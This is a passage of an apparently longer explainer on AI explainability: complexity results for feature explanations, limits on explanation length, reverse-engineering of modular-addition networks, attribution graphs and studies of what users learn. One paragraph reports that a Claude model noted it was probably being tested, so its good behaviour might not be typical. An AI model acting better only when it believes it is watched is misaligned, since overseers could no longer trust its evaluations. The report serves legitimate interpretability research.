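There is only one minimal globally sufficient set of features. Suppose that A and B are both globally sufficient, and that Maria and Tom agree on every feature that belongs to both sets. Suppose also that a third applicant has Maria's values for the features in A and Tom's values for everything else. She agrees with Maria on all of A, so she gets Maria's decision. She also agrees with Tom on all of B, so she gets Tom's decision. Maria and Tom must therefore get the same decision, which means that the features common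 to A and B are sufficient by themselves. If A and B were different minimal sets, these common features would form a smaller sufficient set, so neither A nor B would be minimal.

The proof works only if the invented applicant counts as a possible case. If the features include both high annual income and high monthly income, which always match in reality, then either may be enough for real applicants, so there can be two minimal sets. The theorem avoids this because it also covers impossible applicants.

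There is only one minimal set of features for a global explanation, but it can be long. It contains every feature that, for at least one applicant, would change the decision if it alone changed. For the model with 20 criteria, the set contains all 20. A feature that affects one applicant in a million is included just as income is, and the set doesn't show how any of its features affect the decision.

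The table shows how hard several tasks are. "Fast" means the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a fast method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most computer scientists believe none exists. They expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to be harder still.

| Task | Weighted sum with a threshold | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a smallest sufficient set for one decision | Fast | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
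| Find the smallest global sufficient set | coNP-complete | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Check whether a feature is necessary to one decision | Fast | Fast | Fast |
| Check whether a feature is necessary to every decision | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |

Weighted sums are easy to explain locally because we can see how many points each feature contributes. Suppose a lender gives 5 points for a steady job, 3 for savings, 2 for a guarantor and 1 for a phone contract, and approves anyone with at least 6. An applicant with all four has 11 points, so she could lose 5 and still be approved. To keep the explanation short, we leave out the features worth the fewest points first. She would still be approved without the phone contract and the guarantor, which are worth 3 points together, but losing her savings as well would take away 6 points and she would be rejected. Her job and her savings are therefore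 a smallest sufficient set.

For the global set, we have to find out whether the phone contract *ever* matters. It does if some combination of the other features adds up to exactly 5 points, as a steady job alone does here. With hundreds of features and arbitrary weights, looking for a combination that adds up to a given total is the subset-sum problem, which is known to be hard. But it is hard only when the weights have many digits. An ordinary credit scorecard is easy to check because its weights are small. Fifty features with whole-number weights up to 1,000 can produce only about 50,000 different totals, which a computer can list in a moment.

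For decision trees, the global task is easy because a computer can compare leaves in pairs. A set of features is sufficient if, for every two leaves with different answers, the paths to them require conflicting values for some feature in the set. A tree with 1,000 leaves has fewer than 500,000 pairs. To find the minimal set, we start with all the features and drop each one in turn if the rest are still sufficient. We can go through them in any order, since there is only one minimal set. For a single decision, the order can affect the result, and finding a smallest set may mean searching an enormous number of candidates.

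Both tasks are hard for neural networks, but the global one is less hard. Bassan and colleagues point out that a verification program, which can prove that a network has a given property, could find the global set with roughly one check per feature. Each check might still take impractically long on a large network.

For necessary features, local explanation is easier than global explanation. A feature is necessary to a decision if changing it alone would change the decision, which we can test by running the model once more. To show that a feature is necessary to every decision, we may have to rule out exceptions among all possible cases.

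Neither local nor global explanations are easier to compute in general. Bassan and colleagues call a model interpretable if a computer can find its explanations quickly, whether or not people can understand them. For example, an explanation that lists all 20 criteria doesn't help anyone, even if a program finds it quickly.

*On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification* (Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro, 2025) studies global explanations that state conditions instead of listing features. For a classifier that approves or rejects applicants, a global necessary reason for approval is a condition that every approved applicant meets. If one such condition is "the applicant is male", it exposes a bias. A condition can specify a feature's value, compare the values of two features, or combine such statements with "and" but not with "or".

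These conditions are easy to check for weighted sums, although the smallest global sufficient set can be hard to find. To check whether every approved applicant has a steady job, we imagine an applicant who has no steady job but gets every other point. She has 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points and is approved, so a steady job isn't necessary for approval. For neural networks, this check is coNP-complete too.

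How informative a necessary reason is depends on the decision. In the loan example, the narrowest condition that all approved applicants meet is "income is high and debt is low", which is the exact rule. But the three types of refused applicant have no condition of this kind in common, so we learn nothing about refusals from the same method. If we allowed "or", we could describe every model exactly by listing its approved cases. Calautti and colleagues excluded "or" because such descriptions can become exponentially long.

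### Finding the best few features

Sufficient sets are often long because they allow no exceptions. Koriche and Bounia allow exceptions and limit the length instead. They look for the set of at most k features with the highest global relevance, which is the probability that two random cases get the same decision if they agree on those features.

They write the model's outputs as +1 and −1. For a set of features K, let f_K(x) be the average output over all cases that share x's values on K. They prove that, if the features are independent,

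relevance of K = ½ × (1 + the average of f_K(x)² over all cases).

In the loan example, let K be income alone. Among applicants with high income, half get +1 and half get −1, so the average output is 0. Among those with low income, the average output is −1. The average square is therefore 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the relevance is 0.75, the same value we get by counting matching pairs.

The formula is useful because the average square is a sum of separate contributions from groups of features, and we can estimate these contributions by querying the model. The method searches for large contributions, discards features that play little part in them, and compares all small sets of the remaining features.

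Koriche and Bounia prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the set of features they find has relevance within ε of the best that any k features can achieve. The running time is polynomial in d, (ck/ε)ᵏ and ln(1/δ), where d is the number of features in the model and c is the largest number of values any feature can take. It therefore grows much faster with the length of the explanation than with the number of features in the model. With yes-or-no features, each feature added to the explanation roughly quadruples the number of queries. Halving ε multiplies the number of queries by about 16.

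The local version of the problem is much harder. Koriche and Bounia cite proofs that, under standard assumptions, no fast method can find even a roughly smallest set that explains one decision with high probability. This is true even of decision trees.

Koriche and Bounia's method can find features that matter only in combination. In one artificial test, a decoy feature guaranteed a yes. Without the decoy, the answer was yes only if an even number of certain other features was present. A simpler method, which adds whichever single feature helps most at each step, chose the decoy and then usually stopped, because none of the other features helped by itself. Their method found the complete set in all 40 runs.

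On real data the advantage was small. Across nine datasets, their method found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the simpler method. But the simpler method always came within 0.018 of the best relevance and took a fraction of a second. On the five datasets they report in most detail, their method took 4 to 41 minutes to choose five features.

The guarantee was also very loose in these experiments, because ε was 0.35. For a yes-or-no decision, relevance is never below 0.5, so if the best set scores 0.85 or less, *every* set is within 0.35 of it. The best five-feature sets scored 0.85 or less on three of those five datasets. Reducing ε to 0.035 would take about 10,000 times as many queries, and even at 0.35 the experiments used only a hundredth of the queries the theorem requires.

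With 20 yes-or-no features, a computer can run the model on all million or so possible cases, which is how Koriche and Bounia knew the best sets. Their method should be most useful with many more features. But at around 60 features it took several hours, and no feature had enough influence to pass the method's threshold, so the guarantee was empty.

More fundamentally, the guarantee compares a set only with other sets of the same size. Suppose a model outputs yes when an odd number of 20 features is present. Any three of the features have a relevance of 0.5, the same as no features. Any three the method returned would correctly count as the best three, but we would learn nothing from them about the model's decisions.

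### How long must an accurate explanation be?

Almost every policy on twenty yes-or-no features takes about a million bits to describe exactly. An explanation could be shorter if we allow some errors, but how much shorter?

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the same outputs (its Kolmogorov complexity). Rao proves that any explanation significantly shorter than this program must differ from the model on at least one input. This is true almost by definition, since a shorter program that matched the model on every input would itself be the shortest. The theorem doesn't establish how often the explanation is wrong, which could be once in a million cases.

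Rao makes the much stronger claim that, for models whose answers are random, an explanation must be nearly as long as the full table of answers to get fewer than a quarter of them wrong. This can't be right. We could list the correct answers for slightly more than half of the cases and, for all the others, give whichever answer is more common among them. This explanation would be little more than half as long as the table and would be wrong less than a quarter of the time.

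His method of proof does work for shorter explanations, and the result is still striking. Take a page of 3,000 characters, which is 24,000 bits. There are fewer than 2^24,001 different explanations of at most this length. Choose one of them, then choose a policy at random by tossing a coin for each of the 1,048,576 possible cases. The probability that they agree on at least 59% of cases is no more than

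exp(−2 × 0.09² × 1,048,576) ≈ 2^−24,500,

where 0.09 is how far 59% exceeds the 50% we expect by chance. Even if we add up this probability for every possible page, the total is below 2^−490. For practically every policy, then, the best one-page explanation is only slightly better than guessing.

Many models have numerical outputs that change gradually with the inputs, which makes them easier to approximate. Rao shows how to approximate such a model by dividing the range of inputs into small boxes and stating one value for each box. If we divide each feature into ten parts, two features give 100 boxes, but twenty features give 10^20. The number of boxes is only an upper limit on how many values are needed, because a better method might need far fewer.

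Rao also claims to prove a lower limit for every such function, but a model that always outputs 0.3 is a counterexample. It changes as gradually as possible, and one number describes it perfectly. A counting argument like the one above can show that some smooth functions need an extremely long description, but smoothness alone doesn't tell us whether a given model is one of them.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, measure length by the depth of a decision tree. They fix a collection of simple questions that the tree may ask, and they consider every possible population of cases. For any yes-or-no model, they prove that exactly one of these statements is true:

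- For some populations, no tree of any depth gets close enough to the model.
- Trees can get as close as we like, but the accuracy we ask for sets no limit on the depth, because some populations need much deeper trees than others.
- Some fixed depth is enough for any accuracy and any population.

For example, suppose a model outputs yes for every point inside a circle on a map. If a tree can only test how far east a point is, it can't separate points inside the circle from those directly to the north or south. If it can test which side of any straight line a point is on, it can enclose the circle in a polygon. The closer most cases lie to the edge of the circle, the more sides the polygon needs. But if no cases fall in a narrow ring just outside the circle, a single polygon whose edges stay within the ring classifies every case correctly. Eight sides are enough if the ring's width is a tenth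 of the circle's radius, and 23 are enough if it is a hundredth.

Bressan and colleagues' theorem is surprising because it excludes a middle ground. We might expect some models to need slightly deeper trees each time we ask for more accuracy, whatever the population. They show that if the accuracy we want limits the depth at all, a fixed depth is enough even for perfect accuracy or something arbitrarily close to it. (This assumes that the permitted questions are simple in a technical sense, which straight lines on a map are.)

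A tree of the fixed depth may still be far too large for a reader to follow. With twenty yes-or-no features, a tree that tests all twenty can reproduce any model, so every model has a fixed depth of at most twenty, including the odd-number model, whose tree is much too large to follow.

### Are trained models arbitrary functions?

The counting argument proves that almost no arbitrary function has a short, faithful explanation. This doesn't rule out such an explanation for a trained model's policy or a hiring panel's, because neither policy is a set of independent random decisions.

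The training process is a description of the model. Suppose a bank trains a small network on 1,000 past applicants, each with twenty yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no outcome. These records take up 21,000 bits, and a basic training program might add 20,000 or 30,000. Anyone who has the records, the program and its random settings can reproduce the network exactly. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore far below the million bits that a typical policy needs.

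Still, the instruction "Train this network on these records" hardly explains how the bank decides. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest description, whether or not a person can understand it. The training process shows that the counting argument doesn't apply to the network, but it doesn't provide a short description that anyone could use.

The results of Günther and colleagues also depend on what we know about a model. If all we know is that a network is differentiable, its gradients are uninformative. They can be informative if someone can show that the network's slopes change only gradually, as they do in some accurate image classifiers that researchers have built. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose such properties along with their explanations. They acknowledge that they don't yet know how smooth a model has to be for its explanations to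 be useful in practice, because their definition covers only whether an explanation carries any information, not how much.

The results on computing time have a similar limit. They describe the hardest models of each type, so a verification program may still run quickly on the particular network that a bank uses. We have to study that network itself to find out whether it has a short and faithful explanation, because none of these theorems settles the question.

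## Can a neural network be reverse-engineered completely?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to use a trained neural network's weights to recover the algorithm that turns its inputs into outputs. Programmers do something similar when they work out what a program does from its compiled machine code alone. Complete success would give researchers a mechanistic explanation that is also global, because the algorithm would cover every input.

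Researchers have come close with very small networks that do arithmetic, but nobody has with a large language model. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed openly about whether to keep trying.

### How to check an explanation of the inside

A surrogate model only has to match a network's outputs, but a complete mechanistic explanation also has to be right about the steps in between. One way to check such an explanation is to replace part of the network with the computation it describes for that part, then see whether the outputs change.

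For example, we might think a loan program first stores whether the applicant's income is high and then checks her debt. If so, changing the stored value to "high" for an applicant with low income and low debt should make the program grant the loan. If the program instead looks up its answers in a table, there is no such value to change, and our explanation fails even though it predicted every decision correctly.

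The other check is to prove a minimum accuracy for the network. If we really know how it works, we should be able to prove from its weights, without running it on every input, that it is right at least, say, 95% of the time.

### Addition on a clock face

The best-understood networks do modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 is 1, because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1.

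Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used 113 instead of 12. They trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, combine attention, which moves information between positions in the input, with layers of neurons, which process it. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

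To get unseen pairs right, the network must have learned some rule, and Nanda and colleagues found that it uses trigonometry:

1. It places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock. The number a gets the angle wa, which the network stores as cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. It combines the two numbers' angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
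3. It gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct answer.

One circle isn't enough in practice because a tiny error could make the network give the wrong answer. If neighbouring numbers sit next to each other on the circle, the correct answer scores 1 and the next number scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, on which one step from a number to the next covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of the 113 positions. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and the next number scores about −2.

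The network produces 113 scores for each pair of numbers, about 1.4 million in all. A formula with five fitted coefficients, one per circle, accounts for 95% of the variance in these scores.

Nanda and colleagues then replaced 433 of the network's 512 neurons with a simple formula in sines and cosines. The network's loss, a measure of error that falls as the right answers get more probability, rose by only 3%, and its accuracy didn't change. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much higher. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%.

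That last result supports the explanation but also shows that it is not an exact copy of the network. Like Goldberg's formulas for clinicians, the trigonometric formula does better than what it models because it leaves something out.

The explanation also revealed progress that the network's accuracy did not show. Between roughly the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass through the data, accuracy on unseen pairs barely moved, but inside the network the trigonometric algorithm was gradually replacing the memorised answers.

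### The clock and the pizza

A few months later, *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a slightly different network may do the same sums in a different way. Zhong and colleagues called the trigonometric algorithm the Clock. It needs to multiply values that come from the two numbers, which attention makes possible. They then trained networks with attention fixed to give both numbers equal weight. Without variable attention, the networks settled on a method that Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza.

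In the Pizza algorithm, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoints of all pairs that add up to 4 lie on one line through the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 3 is in the direction of 2, as is the midpoint of 12 and 4, while the midpoint of 6 and 10 is in the opposite direction, towards 8. Pairs that add up to 5 have their midpoints on another line, half an hour further round. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which pair of opposite pizza slices contains the midpoint.

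This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 8. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles, since two numbers opposite each other on one circle may not be opposite on another. One Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with only one circle left in place, and always right with six.

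The two algorithms give different scores:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained 75%.

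Both kinds of network get every sum right, so they have the same decision policy, like the loan programs that check income and debt in different orders.

Most of the networks may do neither. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers passed a strict test of whether they arranged the numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

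### Do the researchers agree on the algorithm?

Many researchers had hoped that networks trained on the same task would learn the same algorithm, an idea known as universality. Without it, they might have to reverse-engineer every new network from scratch. The Pizza algorithm seemed to be a counterexample.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks are two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Each remainder rules out most of the candidates. McCracken and colleagues think each circle in a network also narrows down the answer, but only approximately, by favouring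 a group of candidates.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, looking at the signals that reach the neurons after the attention step. In both networks, these signals formed the same flat disc, the shape expected from the Pizza algorithm. They conclude that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

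Part of this disagreement is about how much detail an algorithm includes. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a general search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. At that level, two networks may be doing the same thing even if their individual calculations differ. But whether the Clock occurs at all is a factual question, and researchers were still arguing about it almost three years after Nanda and colleagues announced that they had fully reverse-engineered the network.

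According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), earlier work described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip and colleagues studied networks with fixed attention and found that the neurons do something like estimating the area under a curve. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle, and the total area gives the score for a candidate answer.

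They also found that the Clock formula fitted their main network's scores better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 compared with 0.86, although the network should have been a Pizza. The reason was a set of weaker signals at twice the main frequencies. These signals are strongest for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, where the Pizza is weakest, so they compensate for it and make the scores look like the Clock's. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles of this kind in their own network but thought they played no significant role in its final predictions.

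Yip and colleagues tested how general their explanation was by training 151 networks that differed only in their random starting points and choice of training pairs. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires. Another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among their 512 neurons.

Even a correct description of the finished network would not explain why training produced it. For example, sines and cosines can do modular addition, but that doesn't imply that training has to find them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) claims to cover the whole process for two-layer networks, from training to the final model. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), a more recent paper, argues that earlier work has not fully explained why training produces the network it does.

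### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the length of a proof to measure how much of a network an explanation covers. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but this takes a long time and requires no understanding of the network. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with much less work.

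They tried this on 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences.

The network gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. For the sequence 5, 21, 10, 20, about 77% of the attention goes to 21 and nearly all the rest to 20, so the network answers 21.

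Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. One fairly short kind of proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers. The structure of these networks guarantees that if a network is right on simplified sequences such as 5, 5, 30, 12 and 9, 9, 30, 12, it is also right on 5, 9, 30, 12. Shorter proofs also replace some of the network's calculations with approximations based on the explanation.

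The table gives the results for four of the strategies. The second column is the number of values that the proof has to look up because the explanation doesn't supply them.

| Proof | Unexplained values | Calculations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | About 1 billion | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | About 16,000 | About 34 million | 95.3% |
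| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | About 8,000 | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also approximate the attention step and a minor pathway | About 8,000 | About 2 million | 28.3% |

The second proof needs about four million times less work than the first and still guarantees 95.3% accuracy, which is good evidence that the researchers understand something about the network. The guarantees then fall quickly even though the networks are just as accurate as before, so the explanation no longer accounts for their accuracy.

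A proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out. Suppose a calculation adds ten numbers and our description of each may be off by 1 in either direction. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and the total is typically off by about 3, but a proof has to allow for 10. In a network, where one step multiplies the results of another, such errors can grow much faster. Gross and colleagues found that separately approximating the matrices behind the attention step made the guarantee worthless, even though the actual error was small. They suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't accumulate.

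Yip and colleagues had the same difficulty with modular addition. The rectangles in their main network miss the true area by only 3% to 5%, but the short proof guarantees only that the error is below 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. They say they don't fully understand how the network places its rectangles.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method can test a mechanistic explanation regardless of how researchers found it, and that it favors explanations that are both accurate and simple. But it is stricter than most people need. The sentence "The network attends to the largest number and copies it" predicts these networks' answers almost perfectly, and a reader can use it without a proof. The method also requires an exact definition of a right answer, which is easy to give for finding the largest of four numbers but not for writing a helpful reply to a letter.

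### One prompt at a time

Large language models are much harder to reverse-engineer, partly because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of the dictionary's features are easy to name because each responds to one topic, such as a particular city or errors in computer code.

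In March 2025 Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a related method to trace individual answers, including the sum for which a Claude model wrongly described carrying the one. They trained a dictionary of features to imitate what the model's layers of neurons compute, then replaced those layers with it. For a given prompt, they recorded which features were active and calculated how much each one contributed to later features and to the answer. They then removed the small contributions to produce a diagram called an attribution graph.

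In one case, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The explanation therefore passed the same kind of test as overwriting the stored income in the loan program.

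An attribution graph is a local explanation because it contains only the features that were active for one prompt. It also takes as given where the model directed its attention, so it can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas". The dictionary doesn't reproduce the model's calculations exactly, and the researchers add the missing part back as unexplained error. The graph always leads to the model's actual answer only because of this correction, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the answer.

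The researchers reported that they got a satisfying explanation for only a minority of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a fraction of what the model was doing. Reading the graph for one short prompt could take hours.

It is hard to combine many graphs into one circuit for the whole model. Listing how strongly each feature is connected to every other, regardless of the prompt, would mean covering about 500 billion pairs for a dictionary of a million features. Many of these connections also have no effect in practice, because the two features are never active in the same text. Researchers have to return to actual prompts to find out which connections matter, and the circuit then depends on which prompts they choose. Connections that run through attention are even harder to map, because they change with the text.

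### Networks that are easier to take apart

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to reverse-engineer, much as developers working with tables of data can choose a readable model. In November 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost all the weights had to be zero. Each neuron connects to only a few others, so there are far fewer paths to follow.

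The researchers looked for the smallest part of a network that could do a particular task, such as ending a piece of text in a Python program with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that began it. In the circuit they found for this task, one component detects a quotation mark, another registers which type it is, and attention carries this information to the end of the text. The network could still do the task when they switched off everything outside the circuit, but not when they switched off only the circuit.

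These explanations are much more complete than attribution graphs because they cover every input of a certain kind rather than one prompt. But they are still regional. A circuit for quotation marks doesn't explain how the network chooses a variable's name, and the circuits for more complicated tasks were harder to describe fully. Networks with so few connections also take a lot of compute to train relative to their abilities, so nobody has built a leading language model this way.

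Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Lee Sharkey and colleagues have tried to split up the weights of ordinary networks instead. They look for simple components that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed for any one input. Dictionaries of features always leave some of the model's activity unexplained, whereas these components account for all the weights by design. But they aren't necessarily understandable, and the early tests used toy networks whose correct decomposition the researchers already knew.

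### Should researchers still aim for the whole?

Neel Nanda, who did most of the work of reverse-engineering the modular addition network, now leads a team at Google DeepMind that has largely given up on complete reverse-engineering. In March 2025 the team reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. In one task, a plain weighted sum of a language model's internal activity, fitted to labelled examples, identified harmful requests better than detectors built from the autoencoders' features, which were supposed to reveal what the model represents.

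In December 2025 the team argued for what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers start with a specific problem, find a task on which they can measure success, and try the simplest method first, even if that only means reading what the model writes. The team thinks complete reverse-engineering has progressed too slowly to help with the powerful systems that companies may build soon. It also worries that without a measurable task, researchers can easily persuade themselves that an appealing explanation is correct.

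Partial understanding can be useful. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour might not have been typical. Researchers weakened the internal signals associated with this suspicion and checked whether the model behaved worse, which they could do without knowing how the rest of the model worked.

Gao defended the more ambitious goal in the same month. He argued that a real understanding of how networks compute is more likely to carry over to later models than a method that happens to work on current ones. He also thinks the field can measure progress well, because researchers can test whether a circuit is sufficient by switching off the rest of the network, as his team did.

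Yip and colleagues give another reason to want a full explanation. Any unexplained part of a network could contain unusual behaviour that nobody has noticed. A detector may catch every harmful request that researchers have thought of, but it can't rule out a hidden tendency that only a rare prompt would trigger, as a guarantee could in principle. Since worst-case proofs become useless so quickly, Gross and colleagues suggest looking for weaker guarantees, which would assume that unexplained errors are typical rather than the worst possible. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has been trying to develop arguments of this kind.

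Another objection to the ambitious programme is the size of the models. Sarkar (2022) argues in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* that people can only take in so much information, so explanations have to leave out more as models grow. But the number of weights is a poor measure of how complicated an explanation must be. The main algorithm in Nanda and colleagues' network, which has more than 200,000 weights, can be described in three short steps.

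A large language model is larger than that network and, unlike it, has learned an enormous number of separate facts, such as the capital of every American state. No rule would let a reader work out that the capital of Texas is Austin rather than Houston. A complete explanation of the model would have to include all of these facts, so it would have to be long, however well researchers understood the machinery that stores and retrieves them. Researchers may still find a short description of that machinery, like the two-sentence account of the panel member who judges applicants by their resemblance to people she remembers.

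## What do users learn from local and global explanations?

An explanation can match a model perfectly and still teach users very little. Most people who receive an explanation, such as loan officers or patients, have a few minutes and no training in machine learning, while researchers who reverse-engineer a network may work for hours on one short prompt.

In experiments, people often feel they understand a model after reading an explanation, but this feeling is a poor guide to whether they can predict what the model will do. Showing people a short formula helps them make these predictions, but it doesn't reliably help them notice when the model is wrong.

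### How to test understanding

Someone who understands a model as a whole should be able to predict its output for a case they haven't seen. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people see a case's features and an explanation, then predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and predict what the model would do if the case were different. For example, they might predict whether a loan model would still approve an applicant if her debt were high.

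Scores on these tests mean little without a baseline. In the loan example, someone who always guesses "refused" is right 75% of the time. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore measures how much people's predictions of a language model's answers improve when they can read its explanation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a task in which expertise and perceptual skill don't help, so anyone who does better than chance has presumably learned something about the model's rule.

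It is much cheaper to ask people how well they understand a model, and many studies do only that.

### From sixteen loans to a whole model

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) compared what people thought they had learned with what they could predict. Participants played private lenders on a website, where a model made of 100 decision trees used seven features to predict each applicant's risk of default. They saw a table of 16 applications. Red shading marked the features that raised an applicant's predicted risk, blue marked those that lowered it, and the strength of the colour showed the Shapley value. Each row was therefore a local explanation. Participants could also view other applications and invent applicants.

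After exploring the table, participants wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model decides. They then answered eight questions about its predictions for other applicants, and finally saw the correct answers. Along the way they rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. A 4 meant they thought they knew which features mattered more than others, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the effect of each value and how the features might interact.

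Forty people did this with a moderator on a video call, and 107 online workers did it alone. The online workers began with a table that had no explanations.

| Average rating after | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model decides | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
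| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Seeing the test results significantly lowered confidence in both groups, but taking the test did not. Writing an explanation made a significant difference only for people with a moderator, who also spent longer on it. By the end, the online workers rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanations.

Someone guessing at random would get 1.86 of the eight questions right on average. People with a moderator got 2.85 and people working alone got 2.66, only about one more than by guessing. Even this difference may not be due to the explanations, because nobody took the test without having seen them. The study is good evidence that people overestimated what they had learned, but we can't tell from it how much the explanations taught them.

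Other work suggests that local explanations can help people predict what a model will do. In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested how well people predicted models' outputs before and after seeing explanations. One popular local method, which approximates the model near each case with a small weighted sum, improved people's predictions for models of tabular data. Most of the other methods had no clear benefit, and people's ratings of the explanations did not show which ones had helped.

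The loan example shows why it is hard to infer a global explanation from local ones. High income has a Shapley value of 0.375 for an applicant with low debt but only 0.125 for one with high debt, because the features interact. To discover the rule, a reader has to notice this difference and work out why it occurs.

Six of Chromik and colleagues' participants thought aloud. One decided that credit history affected the prediction independently of the other features, then found an applicant who didn't fit. Some built rules from a few features, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", and overlooked another feature that also mattered. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. They could follow the explanation for one applicant but had trouble telling how many others it applied to.

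### Why people overrate what they understand

Chromik and colleagues attribute their results to the illusion of explanatory depth, which the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described in 2002. People with this illusion think they understand how something works more deeply than they do.

*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments. People rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanism. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

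One likely cause is that we mistake being able to name a device's parts for knowing how they work together. We also rarely have to explain mechanisms, and it's hard to say what a complete explanation would include, whereas it's obvious whether we can name the capital of France. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people also confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. For example, someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a speaker probably wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves.

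A list of a model's features could easily produce the same illusion, because it names the parts without showing how they interact.

The illusion may not account for the whole drop in ratings. Online workers tended to lower their ratings even when they had answered five of the eight questions correctly, which is far better than guessing. They may have expected a higher score, in which case their final ratings could be too low.

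### Every rule, or only the patient's

With a global explanation, people might not have to piece together how a model works from individual cases. In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) showed 49 people explanations of small decision trees that predicted patients' risk of coronary heart disease. The local explanation gave the rule that classified a particular patient as high risk. The global explanation listed all the tree's rules for high risk and identified the one that applied to the patient.

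Participants then rated whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient. They also marked the features they thought were important to the model, and the researchers compared these with the features in the explanation. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 1.

| Explanation | Felt understanding | Error in marking features |
|---|---|---|
| Local, smaller tree | 0.71 | 0.07 |
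| Local, larger tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
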